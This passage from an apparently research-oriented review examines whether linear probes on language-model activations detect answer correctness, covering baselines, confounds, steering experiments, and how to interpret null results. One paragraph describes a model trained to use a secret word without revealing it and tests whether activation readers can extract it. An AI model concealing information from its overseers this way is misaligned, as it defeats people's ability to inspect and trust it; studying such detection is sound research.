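| Activation at the best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Twice as many logits as layers | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| As many logits as layers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Logits of "Yes" and "No" only | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Guessing | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The two logits that determined the reply contained almost no information about these properties, but the few dozen highest logits contained most of what the activations did. This was true even for properties the question didn't mention. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not test correctness, but their result makes the success of late probes less surprising, because a property can remain in the last layer, and even in the logits, without affecting the decision. A late probe's success is therefore no evidence that the model has turned correctness into a decision.

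To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see what the answer depends on. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Parameters to Answers* with questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?". They took the difference between the activations for two countries, removed the part that distinguishes continents, and treated the rest, $r$, as the direction representing which country the question is about. If an activation lies a distance $\alpha$ along $r$ from the midpoint between the two questions' activations, subtracting $2\alpha r$ moves it to the other country's side.

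In Qwen-2.5-3B, this began to change both the answer and the later representation of the continent while that representation was still forming. Wei and colleagues also used prompts that named two countries and asked about the first or the second. The answer depended less on a general direction for which country was requested in later layers than in earlier ones, but it still depended on the continent.

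This is closer to a real shift from question to answer than anything a plot or a probe can show. But the shift was incomplete, because the direction for a particular pair of countries still affected the answer in Qwen's late layers. It also wasn't universal, because a Llama model showed no sustained range of layers where the direction for the request mattered. And the shift is to the answer itself, "Africa" or "Asia", rather than to a judgement that an answer is right.

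Late activations also seem to be specific to each answer when a model reasons in steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copied late-layer activations from a written chain of reasoning into a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. On average, 17% of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B made the model answer correctly, including some from chains that had ended in a wrong answer. A probe predicted which activations would work, with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80.

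The researchers then built a direction for each question from the activations that had worked and those that had failed, and rotated the last activation of the direct prompt towards it. In Llama, average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. The per-question method can't be used to answer new questions, because they used the right answers to select the activations. But its result suggests that much of the useful information in late layers concerns what the answer to a particular question is or how to reach it, which a single direction for "right" would miss.

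## What does a successful probe show?

A high-scoring probe can support three claims of increasing strength, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Activations predict correctness | On new questions, the probe beats shuffled labels, control tasks and simple features of the prompt |
| Activations add to what the output reveals | The best predictor built from the output improves when it also receives the activations |
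| The model uses the signal | Changing the signal inside the model changes the answer as the claim predicts |

### Predicting correctness from activations

Programming tasks suit the first claim because running the code shows whether it is correct. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 LiveCodeBench tasks to Qwen3-4B and saved the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. The model's first program passed the tests on 40.1% of the tasks. A linear probe predicted which programs would pass, with a mean AUROC of 0.881 across 50 random train-test splits.

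Researchers can test such a result by assigning the labels at random and repeating the whole procedure. The AUROC should then be about 0.5. A higher value means that the procedure produces good scores even when there is nothing to detect, for instance because the researcher chose the layer on the test set. With 36 passes and 53 failures, about the size of Di Cicco's test sets, a worthless probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{90/(12\times 36\times 53)} \approx 0.063$. The best of eight independent layers would average about 0.59. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring layers are similar. Di Cicco avoided this problem by using only the training tasks to choose among eight layers.

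Shuffling has to preserve any grouping in the labels. If several answers to one question share a label, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole questions. Shuffling each answer's label separately would hide a leak between the training and test sets, because answers to the same question would no longer share a label.

A control task checks whether a probe can succeed by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced it for probes that classify words, for example as nouns or verbs. Each distinct word gets a random class and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always belong to class 3. A probe can predict these classes in new sentences only by memorising each word's class. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe could have memorised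 the real classes too.

A control task for correctness could give each answer string a random label, so that "196" always counts as right and "Paris" as wrong, whatever the question. This control is useful when the same answers recur in the training and test sets. If all the test answers are new, the probe can't learn their random labels from the training set, and its control score will be near 0.5 however powerful it is.

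Neither check detects a confound, which is some other property that predicts the real labels and also shows up in the activations. Random labels break the link to the confound along with everything else. Prompt length is a simple example, since longer programming tasks tend to be harder. To remove it, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each coordinate $h_j$ of the activation as a function of the number of tokens $t$, and subtracted it:

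$$\tilde h_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j t).$$

| What the classifier received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.881 |
| Activations with length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length only | 0.657 |

Removing a linear fit to length leaves any nonlinear dependence on length in place. But three nonlinear classifiers given only the length did no better than logistic regression, so length can't account for most of the probe's score.

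Task difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. The tasks come in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco's baselines include neither the tier nor the wording of the task. Suppose the tiers were equally common and the model passed 80% of easy tasks, 32% of medium ones and 8% of hard ones. These figures are invented, but they match the overall pass rate, and predicting success from the tier alone would then give an AUROC of 0.83. The result therefore shows that the activations predict success, but they may do so only because they contain a good estimate of how hard the task is.

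*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses stricter baselines, comparing each probe with the best of four classifiers that receive only features of the question, including its wording, length, subject and expected difficulty. On a benchmark of 784 questions, the correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because moving to Qwen3-4B changed the margin by less than 2 points. One possible cause is that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, while the reports on the other models describe no such stage. Nobody has tested this explanation by training a model with and without that stage.

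Another check replaces the model's activations with those of a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own representation of the question or another model's. On standard evaluations, the model's own activations had no advantage. They suggest this is because models largely get the same questions right. A probe can then do well by detecting questions that are hard for language models in general.

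The labels can also introduce a confound. When Kirin limited solutions to school mathematics problems to 224 new tokens, 60.6% counted as correct. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the readable answers were correct. Many of the "wrong" labels at the 224-token limit therefore meant only that the model ran out of tokens, and a probe trained on them would partly predict whether a solution is long.

Even with good labels, a probe may detect something that usually accompanies correctness rather than correctness itself. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. For example, a model asked where a scientist was born might name the city where she worked. This error draws on real knowledge about her, and Cheang and colleagues find that the activations for such errors largely overlap with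 those for correct answers. Errors that don't draw on knowledge of the subject form separate clusters, which makes them easy to detect. A probe could therefore score well on a dataset with many of these errors and still miss most of the errors that do draw on knowledge.

A researcher can look for such shortcuts by removing the information that a real judgement would need. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave models premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. For Qwen3-0.6B, a probe for the conclusion's validity had an AUROC of 0.962. It still reached 0.817 without the premises, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. When the invalid conclusions were valid ones with only the roles of people or things swapped, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This is good evidence that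 the activations also reflect the relation between premises and conclusion.

### What the output already reveals

Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 conclusions in the main test, although half were invalid. The logits it assigned to "YES" and "NO" still contained information about validity, so this is not a clear case of hidden knowledge. The margin, which is the "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit, had an AUROC of 0.887 by itself. It was usually higher for valid conclusions, but the model answers "YES" whenever the margin is positive, and it was positive for every conclusion, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the threshold from zero to 2.93, a value that Villuri and colleagues fitted on other problems, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect because they shifted the average margin to about zero.

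| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The activations improved on the margin alone, but by only about 0.01 in the two larger models. They helped more on another task, where the model had to follow an ant's moves on a grid and judge a claim about the ant's final position. On short paths, the smallest model's probe scored 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the margin.

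Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier papers call hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Their experiments support this for yes-or-no judgements on artificial problems. The conclusion is less convincing for the earlier work they cite, which found a relative gap of 40% between what activations and token probabilities reveal about factual answers. That work counted how often the right answer scored higher than a wrong one. A misplaced threshold doesn't change such rankings, so it can't explain the gap.

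When models write their own answers, visible features of the text may show which ones are wrong. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves and used two larger models to grade them. A classifier using ten visible features, such as length, format and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947 on Qwen3-4B's answers under strict grading. The probe had an AUROC of 0.818, and combining the two gave no improvement. With cruder labels based on keywords, the classifier scored 0.870 and the probe 0.856.

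Simple features did so well because these small models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions. Strict grading accepted only 5.5% of the answers. A fluent wrong answer such as "14 x 14 = 197" has the same length and format as the right one, so the result is probably weak evidence about models whose mistakes look like good answers. It does show that a probe's success in ordinary generation isn't enough to establish hidden knowledge. Kirin found something similar with a more capable text-based predictor, a language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens of reasoning, which predicted correctness about as well as the probe.

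The most direct way to measure what activations add is to build the best possible predictor without them and then include them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to name the standard identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The other was a multiple-choice test. Each of five classifiers used a different input: the chosen answer, its surface form, the text, the prompt, or the token probabilities together with agreement between repeated samples. Another classifier combined their scores, first without and then with a score from the activations.

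| Model and task | Output and prompt | Activations only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The probes performed better on identifiers than on multiple choice, but they improved less on the baseline, which was already close to perfect for identifiers. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826. The baseline was this high partly because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test sets. A control task would be useful here because a classifier can memorise which identifiers are invented.

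The small gains can also be measured as a share of the baseline's errors. One minus the AUROC is the share of pairs that a predictor ranks in the wrong order. For Qwen on identifiers, this fell from 0.0111 to 0.0095, or by 14%. The reductions in the other three rows are 14%, 16% and 24%. So using the activations removed a modest but fairly similar share of the ranking errors on both tasks.

The gain also depends on how much of the output the baseline receives. In the multiple-choice test, Llama often wrote an explanation along with its letter. When the baseline received the whole response as well as the chosen option, Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. A stronger text baseline might reduce it further. But Li, Ma and Wang used only one layer, at 70% of the depth, and a better choice of layer might raise the gain.

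Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured the overlap with confidence across 14 models. The target was each token's loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. This is not the same as whether an answer is right. Carmichael used partial correlations, which remove the part of a relationship that a third variable explains:

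$$\rho_{pl\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{pl} - \rho_{pc}\,\rho_{lc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{pc}^2)(1-\rho_{lc}^2)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probe's score, $l$ is the loss, and $c$ is the model's confidence, meaning the highest probability it assigns to any next token. If the probe's score and the loss have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence, the partial correlation is $(0.5-0.36)/0.64 \approx 0.22$, so confidence accounts for more than half of the apparent signal.

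In the actual models, controlling for confidence and the length of the activation vector removed 44% to 76% of the correlation, with an average of 60.3%. Confidence and loss come from the same next-token probabilities, so the overlap may well be smaller for the correctness of whole answers. The remaining correlation was clear in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but close to the detection limit in the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

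### How a weak baseline creates hidden knowledge

A probe can also outperform the model's output simply because the output score is poor. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines a widely available software library that prompts a model to say whether its answer is true and records the probability of the word "True". The library reads this probability at a position where the model writes a different token. For Qwen3-4B, the resulting AUROC was 0.423 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 0.185 on trivia. On trivia, wrong answers therefore usually scored higher than right ones, and almost any probe would beat such a baseline.

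Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) report a much larger advantage for probes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave five model variants multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. Probes at the last token detected the altered contexts with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.994. For signals from the output, such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, the best AUROCs were only 0.574 to 0.694.

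Goel and colleagues' experiment differs from the other studies mainly in its label, which depends on whether the text given to the model contains an error. The other studies mostly predict whether the model's own answer is wrong. Anyone who redoes the arithmetic in the prompt can find the error without access to the activations. The experiment shows that the model's reply gives little sign of the error.

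The baselines also differ. Goel and colleagues compared the probe with six output signals one at a time, and trained no classifier on those signals or on the prompt. Li, Ma and Wang trained classifiers on the prompt, the text and the probabilities together. A gap of 0.30 over a single signal is therefore compatible with a gain of 0.03 over a combined baseline.

The advantage disappeared when Goel and colleagues used the same probe scores to predict which altered problems a model would get wrong after getting the original version right. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.53, close to chance. So the score for a corrupted context doesn't predict failure, but a probe trained on the failures themselves might do better. The estimates are also uncertain because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems without any added error, which leaves few failures that the error could have caused.

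### Does the model use the signal?

The third claim requires evidence from an intervention. Patching experiments by Wong and colleagues provide some for multiple-choice questions, since changing a probe's direction at the line breaks changed the answer. Attempts to correct mistakes with a decodable direction have been much less successful.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of about 10,000 medical exam questions. Liu selected wrong answers of at least 200 tokens to questions that the model got right at least 60% of the time, and called these errors "overthinking". Over 99% of all wrong answers were longer than 200 tokens, so the category effectively consists of occasional errors on questions the model usually gets right.

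A probe separated these errors from correct answers with up to 81.5% accuracy. Separating them from other errors was harder. Accuracy there was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. In a related test with three kinds of error, the probe was 51.5% accurate on real labels and 34.6% accurate on shuffled ones, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Liu then tried to correct the errors by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

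$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The 29 configurations used differences in means, probe weights, several layers at once, combinations of up to five directions, and directions from the end of the prompt. None reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. The most specific direction changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to 2.4), and a general direction from wrong to right lowered it by 12.1 points. Steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, so the vectors were strong enough to have an effect. The same code also steered refusals successfully, so a programming error is unlikely.

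Liu's main explanation is that the direction overlaps with the computation needed to answer the question. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average. This suggests that the model uses something along the direction. A learned nonlinear change, which could vary with the activation, raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong.

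A simpler reason to expect a fixed vector to fail is that it is the same for every question, while the correction a wrong answer needs depends on the question. If the model should answer B to one question and D to the next, a single vector cannot supply both letters and will tend to favour one of them. Liu observed steered answers shifting towards a single option. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that directions built for each question raised Llama's accuracy, while their average had no effect.

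Timing may matter too. Liu's probe used the activation after the model had finished its answer. At the end of the prompt, accuracy was only 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of the signal arises while the model is writing. Some of that signal could be a consequence of the mistake, and changing that part wouldn't prevent the mistake.

The failure of fixed steering therefore shows that a direction that predicts correctness well enough may still be useless for correcting answers, but it doesn't prove that the model doesn't use its correctness signal. Kirin had similar results with a looped model. Steering along probe directions, branching from altered activations and giving difficult questions extra passes all failed to improve the answers.

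Refusals are easier to steer, perhaps because they begin similarly whatever the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushing Qwen3-1.7B along a refusal direction made every reply to a question it had got wrong begin like a refusal. Only about a third of these replies became actual refusals, and forcing the same opening words produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the correct answers intact. The direction controls how the reply begins, but there is no evidence that it controls what the model can recall.

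A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the signal the probe detects. Liu's correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.610 on the medical test questions, compared with 0.569 for the best of five confidence measures from the same output. Withholding the 40% of answers that looked least reliable raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, but the request changed the answers and lowered their accuracy. Agreement among ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.804 on the training questions, but it took ten times as much computation.

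## What follows when a projection or a probe finds nothing?

If right and wrong answers overlap in a PCA plot, that does not by itself show that the activations contain no correctness signal. PCA ranks directions by variance, so a plot of two components often misses a signal that is present. In the late layers that Wong and colleagues studied, inferring from the plot that there was no signal would have been wrong, because probes still worked there. A failed probe does not prove that the signal is absent either, since a probe can also miss one.

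### How much should a null change your mind?

A null is a result in which a method finds nothing. How much it should count depends on the method's power, the chance that it detects a signal that really exists. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a signal before the test, $d$ the power and $a$ the false-alarm rate. After a null, the probability of a signal is

$$P(\text{signal} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-a)}.$$

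These illustrative figures assume a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Probability before the test | After a null, power 30% | After a null, power 80% | After a null, power 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 87% | 65% | 32% |

Starting from even odds that a signal exists, a null result from a method that detects 30% of real signals leaves a 42% chance that it does. If the method detects 95% of them, the chance falls to 5%. The higher starting odds in the second row are probably closer to the truth for many correctness experiments, because labelled probes have already found such signals in many models. With those odds, a null result leaves considerable doubt even when the method detects most real signals.

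Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions fail for different reasons. Five independent null results, each from a test with 30% power, would lower the probability that a signal exists from 50% to 18%. Five PCA plots of neighbouring layers are far from independent, because the same high-variance features can hide the signal in all of them.

Power also depends on the size of the signal. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses the common standard of 80% power. If the test set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a trained probe needs a true AUROC of about 0.64 to reach that standard with 100 test questions, 0.55 with 1,000 and 0.51 with 10,000. A null result on 100 questions is therefore weak evidence against a true AUROC of 0.60.

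The choice of test also affects whether a difference is detected. In simulations, *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) found that tests comparing the class averages had more power than tests of classification accuracy. This is probably because accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each example falls, not how far it is from the threshold.

### The Othello model

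The best-known misleading null result from a probe comes from the board game Othello, where the probe's target was the state of the board rather than correctness. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games. The model saw only lists of moves, never a board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

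Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the model kept track of the board. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. They got 27% to 29% wrong on an untrained copy of the network, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with one hidden layer, which can combine coordinates nonlinearly, got only 1.7% wrong at their best layer, against about 25% or more on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

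Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but changed the labels. They called each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These are their accuracies at the best layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
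| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A simplified example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. One coordinate records whose turn it is and the other who owns the disc:

| Player to move | Disc | Turn | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | White | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | −1 | 1 |

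The black and white discs both average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero. No straight line separates the two colours. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one, so a nonlinear probe can tell them apart. The second coordinate alone is enough to determine ownership.

Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses these directions. They pushed its activations from "yours" towards "mine" for one disc and checked the predicted moves against the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the push. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe with the new labels works even on a single-layer Othello model.

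The 75% in the table isn't evidence that the model tracks flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a baseline classifier on who had placed each disc, with no information about flips. It reached 80%, above the 74% that Garg uses for the linear black-and-white probe. The linear probe for mine and yours reached 99%, compared with 81% for the same kind of baseline.

The original null result was correct for the labels Li and colleagues tested, since there was no linear code for black and white. The mistake was to infer that there was no linear code for the board. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions".

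Correctness could have the same structure. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the correct answer to a question is yes and −1 when it is no, and a second coordinate encodes the offered answer in the same way. The offered answer is correct when the two coordinates agree, so a linear probe for correctness would fail, as it did for black and white. Probes trained separately on offered "yes" and offered "no" answers would both succeed. Linear correctness probes work too often for this structure to be the rule, but it could explain some of their failures.

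### Features that are not one direction

Several other features need more than one direction. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) cites work in which models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. In another example, a model predicting where to break a line of text represents the character count along a curve.

Whether a linear probe can separate points on a circle depends on the labels. If the seven days lie in order around a circle in a plane, one straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the rest. No single line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because Tuesday and Thursday lie between them. A classifier with a separate weight vector for each day can still identify all seven, and the same kind of classifier could identify the digits that Sun and colleagues found on a circle.

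Even when activations form a curve in a plot, the model may not use the positions between the points. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B in equal steps around the circle formed by the weekdays at an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, which suggests seven separate states rather than a continuous scale. A nonlinear arrangement may therefore be simpler than it looks, and if one linear direction doesn't detect a feature, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

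### What to try after a null

A researcher can narrow down the explanations in this order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Score more components numerically. Calculate held-out AUROCs for the first 50 components, say, instead of looking at a plot of two. This tests whether the signal was just outside the plot. With prompts giving a time and a weekday, Gupta and colleagues found that the first component mostly followed the time. The weekdays appeared in the second and third.

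2. Remove variation with a known cause. For offered options, subtract each question's average. For predicting whether a coming answer will be right, there is only one activation per question, so normalise within topics instead. If a separation appears, the removed variation was hiding it. If none appears, that source of variation was probably not the main problem.

3. Fit a labelled linear probe on the same activations, with the same questions, layer and token. Success means that the projection was at fault. Failure makes the lack of labels a less likely explanation. The probe should receive the whole activation. The probes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* first reduce it to 16 principal components, so they could miss a signal for the same reason as a plot, although the paper also tries up to 64.

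4. Vary the layer and token, and choose among them on separate data. This tests whether the signal was somewhere else. In that paper's unlabelled plots of Qwen3-1.7B, refusals were mixed with right and wrong answers at layer 14 but formed their own cluster at layer 28.

5. Try a nonlinear probe. Success means that the signal was present in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. It is also worth training separate linear probes for each value of a known property, such as whose turn it is, which needs less data and is easier to interpret. A nonlinear probe may compute the target itself from other information in the activation, so its success is weaker evidence that the model has computed it.

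6. Add an artificial signal of known size and repeat the analysis. If the method misses it, the null can't rule out a real signal of that size and form.

7. Report an upper bound with its interval, along with the layers, tokens, labels and classifiers tested. This prevents readers from taking the null as evidence against signals that the experiment could not detect.

Removing variation can reduce power. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used simulations to study a probe for whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training. The method corrects for surface differences between texts using a feature that the researcher chooses. When that feature was only loosely related to the real source of the differences, power fell from 82.5% to 45%. The false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

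### Finding the detection limit

To plant a signal for offered options, the researcher can start with the real activations and shuffle the labels among each question's options. This breaks the link to correctness but keeps the natural variation. The next step is to add a small difference between the two groups:

$$h_i' = h_i + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\, y_i u.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for options now labelled right and −1 for the others, and $u$ is a direction of length 1. The planted signal moves the two class averages $\epsilon$ apart. The researcher repeats the whole analysis, including any choice of layer, many times at each $\epsilon$ and finds the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the method detects the signal in 80% of runs.

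The detection limit depends on the direction of the planted signal. In the two-dimensional example with topic and correctness, a gap of 2 is easy to detect along the correctness axis but gives an AUROC of only 0.56 along the topic axis. A fair test should therefore plant signals along several directions, including some with high natural variance. It should also plant them in more than one form, because multiplying the signal by another property, as in Othello, can make it undetectable by a linear probe however large $\epsilon$ is.

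In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) tested whether 15 internal measurements could identify small networks from different training runs that would respond alike to a change in training. The measurements improved the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo runs did at least as well. To check this null result, Truong added a known signal to the measurements. The test detected it reliably only at a strength of 0.710, whereas the signal already in the measurements had a strength of 0.092 on the same scale.

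Truong concludes that low sensitivity is unlikely to explain the null result, but limits this conclusion to linear signals of 0.710 or more. The estimated real signal was almost eight times weaker than that limit, so the test could easily have missed it.

A test can appear sound and still have almost no power to detect a real effect. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict whether an image classifier's answer is right. They asked whether internal routing signals, such as the weights a model gives to its earlier layers, improve that prediction beyond what the output alone allows. They first replaced the correctness labels with artificial ones that depended only on the model's confidence, so the routing signals could add no information. A nonlinear probe still showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests.

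The false alarms occurred because the software chose when to stop training by accuracy, while the researchers compared the probes by the quality of their probabilities. Using probability quality for both removed all the false alarms in this comparison. But when Liang and colleagues planted a weak real signal, the repaired test found it in 0 of 20 runs in each of two settings. If a test never reports a signal, a null result doesn't change the probability that one exists.

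A different test compared the real routing signals with shuffled versions that kept their relation to the output. It detected the same planted signal in 11 and 10 of 20 runs, and gave 0 and 1 false alarms in 20 runs without a signal. Starting from even odds, a null result from this test would leave about a one-in-three chance that a signal of that size exists.

A method that detects one signal in a model's activations can miss another. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested "readers", language models trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, which had learned to use a secret word without revealing it. In the clearest case, a general reader named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for readers trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for readers trained on a model with the same secret. Linear probes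 could still decode the word from the activations of the readers that failed to name it. Checking these readers with other words would have overstated their reliability on the secret word.

Planting the signal in real activations is also safer than planting it in simulated ones. In Braun's simulations, the method reached about 80% power for a difference of one or two accuracy points. On real models, the correction for surface differences varied more than the method assumed. Including this variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun found no evidence that the models recognised questions from training, but leaves open whether they have such a signal.

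### From "nothing" to an upper bound

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.52 on 1,000 balanced test questions. The standard error is about 0.018, so the 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 0.56. The researcher can say that this probe's AUROC is probably no higher than 0.56 on questions of this kind, but not that no signal exists.

This interval covers only the noise in the test set. With more training examples, the same kind of probe might find a better direction. The researcher can bound the signal itself by planting signals of known size. If a planted signal with $\epsilon = 0.8$ gives an AUROC of 0.52 or less in only 5% of runs, the researcher can exclude signals of that size and form with 95% confidence. The researcher must refit the probe in each run, because resampling only the test questions leaves out the variation from training.

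The bound from a null result applies only to the questions used. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B had no clear advantage over the prompt baselines on the main question set. On two sets of trivia questions, it had advantages of roughly 4 and 10 points, as inferred from the reported ratios to Llama's results. The first result was a reasonable null, but it would not have justified claiming that Qwen has no correctness signal.

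A null result is informative when the method would very probably have detected any signal large enough to matter, in the form and place the claim is about. For example, Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between two weekdays on the circle represent the time of day. Moving an activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Moving it the same distance in another direction, derived from early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The prompts and measurement could therefore detect an effect of time, which makes the null result along the circle convincing for interventions of this size.

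### Searching until something turns up

Trying more methods reduces the risk of missing a signal, but it increases the risk of finding one that isn't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the problem in a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Some principal components across its layers correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at a level that was significant before such a correction, although the network had learned nothing.

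The paper notes that these correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests. If a researcher tests 50 components at each of 28 layers with a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 70 of the 1,400 tests will look significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but a test that would have detected a signal 80% of the time then detects it only about 9% of the time. After this correction, finding nothing can again be weak evidence that no signal exists, which is the problem the broad search was meant to fix.

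Fitting one labelled probe to many components avoids much of the multiple-testing problem, because it replaces many tests with one. Trying several layers, tokens or types of probe brings some of the problem back. If seven independent searches each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%, so the final choice still needs a single test on new questions.

An untrained network is another useful comparison. Othello probes on an untrained network had an error rate of about 27%, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty", because even random layers preserve some information about the moves. Beating a constant guess therefore doesn't show that training produced the signal. A flexible probe can also calculate a property that the model never computed. For example, if an activation preserves the tokens for 14 times 14, a probe with enough data and capacity could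 do the multiplication itself. When a fact follows from the input, a failed probe is therefore far from enough evidence that no possible classifier could find a signal.

### When there may be nothing to find

Sometimes a projection or a probe finds nothing because the model doesn't represent correctness. A model trained to predict text can often produce likely continuations without separately representing whether they are correct. If its training text repeats a falsehood as often as a fact, it may store both in the same way. A probe could then detect which answer the model will give, but find nothing that marks the answer as wrong.

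Othello-GPT shows how a model might succeed without computing a property that seems necessary. Near the end of a game, Nanda and colleagues could often decode the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may be enough to find legal moves. The board probes also became less accurate late in the game. The researchers don't know whether the model stops tracking the whole board because it has an easier method, or uses another method because it can't track the board well. Changing the board representation in these positions still changed the model's moves, so the model still used that representation.

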